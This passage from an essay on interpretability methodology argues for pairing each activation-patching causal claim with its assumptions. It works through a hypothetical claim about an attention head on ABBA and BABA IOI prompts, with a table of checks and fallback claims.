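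The strongest objection to requiring a list of assumptions is that the list would become boilerplate. Different patching claims need different assumptions, so researchers who copied the same list into every paper would comply with the rule without helping readers see which assumptions matter. For example, a researcher can estimate the average effect of noising a head on a stated set of prompts directly from the runs, even if they have missed other pathways, but claiming that the head is the only route requires assuming that they have missed none.

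A field with a tradition of stating assumptions can still draw unsound inferences. Fu and Slough found that political scientists, who have borrowed heavily from econometrics, routinely inferred mechanisms from group differences, which requires an exclusion assumption.

Validation and identification are also less strictly separated in a network than in economics, because researchers can test many assumptions with additional runs. The completeness test in the 2022 IOI study is one example, yet the first audit records no falsifiability test for that study.

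These objections apply more to a fixed section in every paper than to disclosure itself. A short statement next to each causal claim, linking every assumption to a run that could contradict it, would give readers most of the benefit.

### Working through "this head matters only for ABBA prompts"

Taken literally, this claim covers all text, so the researcher would have to show that the head has no effect on any text except ABBA prompts. Suppose the researcher means only that, among IOI prompts, the model uses the head when the names are in ABBA order and not when they are in BABA order.

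The researcher first noises the whole head in both orders. Suppose this lowers the logit difference by 1.2 on ABBA prompts, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 1.4, and by 0.05 on BABA prompts, with an interval of −0.15 to 0.25. If the researcher decided in advance that effects smaller than 0.2 in either direction are negligible, they can't yet claim that the head matters only on ABBA prompts, because the BABA interval extends beyond 0.2. Four times as many prompts would halve that interval's width. If the estimate stayed the same, the new interval would be −0.05 to 0.15, which is within the limit.

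Each remaining assumption needs its own check:

| Assumption | Run or comparison that tests it | Claim that remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance did not select the head | Repeat the comparison for this head alone on new prompts | The head is a candidate for further testing |
| Its effect on BABA prompts is negligible on average | Check that the whole interval is within the limit set in advance | The head matters more for ABBA prompts, if the difference itself is reliable |
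| Positive and negative effects do not cancel on BABA prompts | Examine the individual effects, and remeasure the largest with other corrupted prompts | The average effect on BABA prompts is negligible |
| The result does not depend on the templates | Test both orders in new templates | The claim holds for the original templates |
| Name order matters, not the distance between names | Vary the distance within each order | The head's effect depends on distance, or on distance and order together |
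| The corruption does not create the difference | Use the same three-name prompt for both orders, then repeat with other corruptions | The claim holds for one kind of corruption |
| The output measure does not create the difference | Compare the logit difference, the two separate logits and the final normalisation factor | The chosen output measure is more sensitive to the head on ABBA prompts |
| The rest of the model does not create the difference | Add denoising runs and compare the interaction effect in both orders | The model depends more on the head for ABBA prompts, given the state of its other components |
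| No backup hides the head's contribution to BABA prompts | Noise the head with possible backups held at their clean values, then noise them together | The model can do without the head on BABA prompts |
| The head itself behaves differently in the two orders | Compare its attention scores and its output | The head does the same thing, but the model uses the result differently |

The distance check is necessary because swapping the first two names also changes the distance between the repeated name's two mentions. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John's two mentions are two tokens closer together than in the BABA version. The researcher can add the same small number of neutral words after the first two names in both the ABBA and BABA prompts to test whether the effect depends on name order or distance.

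The backup check takes two steps because the first detects only preemption and the second is needed to detect overdetermination. Even a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects does not prove that one head backs up the other, as heads 8.6 and 10.7 illustrate.

The claim rests on patching, so it doesn't need the exclusion assumption. But patching only one direction inside the head might activate an otherwise unused pathway, so the researcher should repeat the patch without the direction's null-space component. If most of the effect disappears, the researcher can claim only that this direction can influence the output, not that the model normally uses it.

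Suppose the head fails only the check for backups, because noising it together with another head lowers the logit difference on BABA prompts far more than noising either head alone. The researcher could then report: "On IOI prompts in the tested templates, noising this head with three-name activations lowers the logit difference by about 1.2 in ABBA order and by less than 0.2 in BABA order, where another head may compensate."
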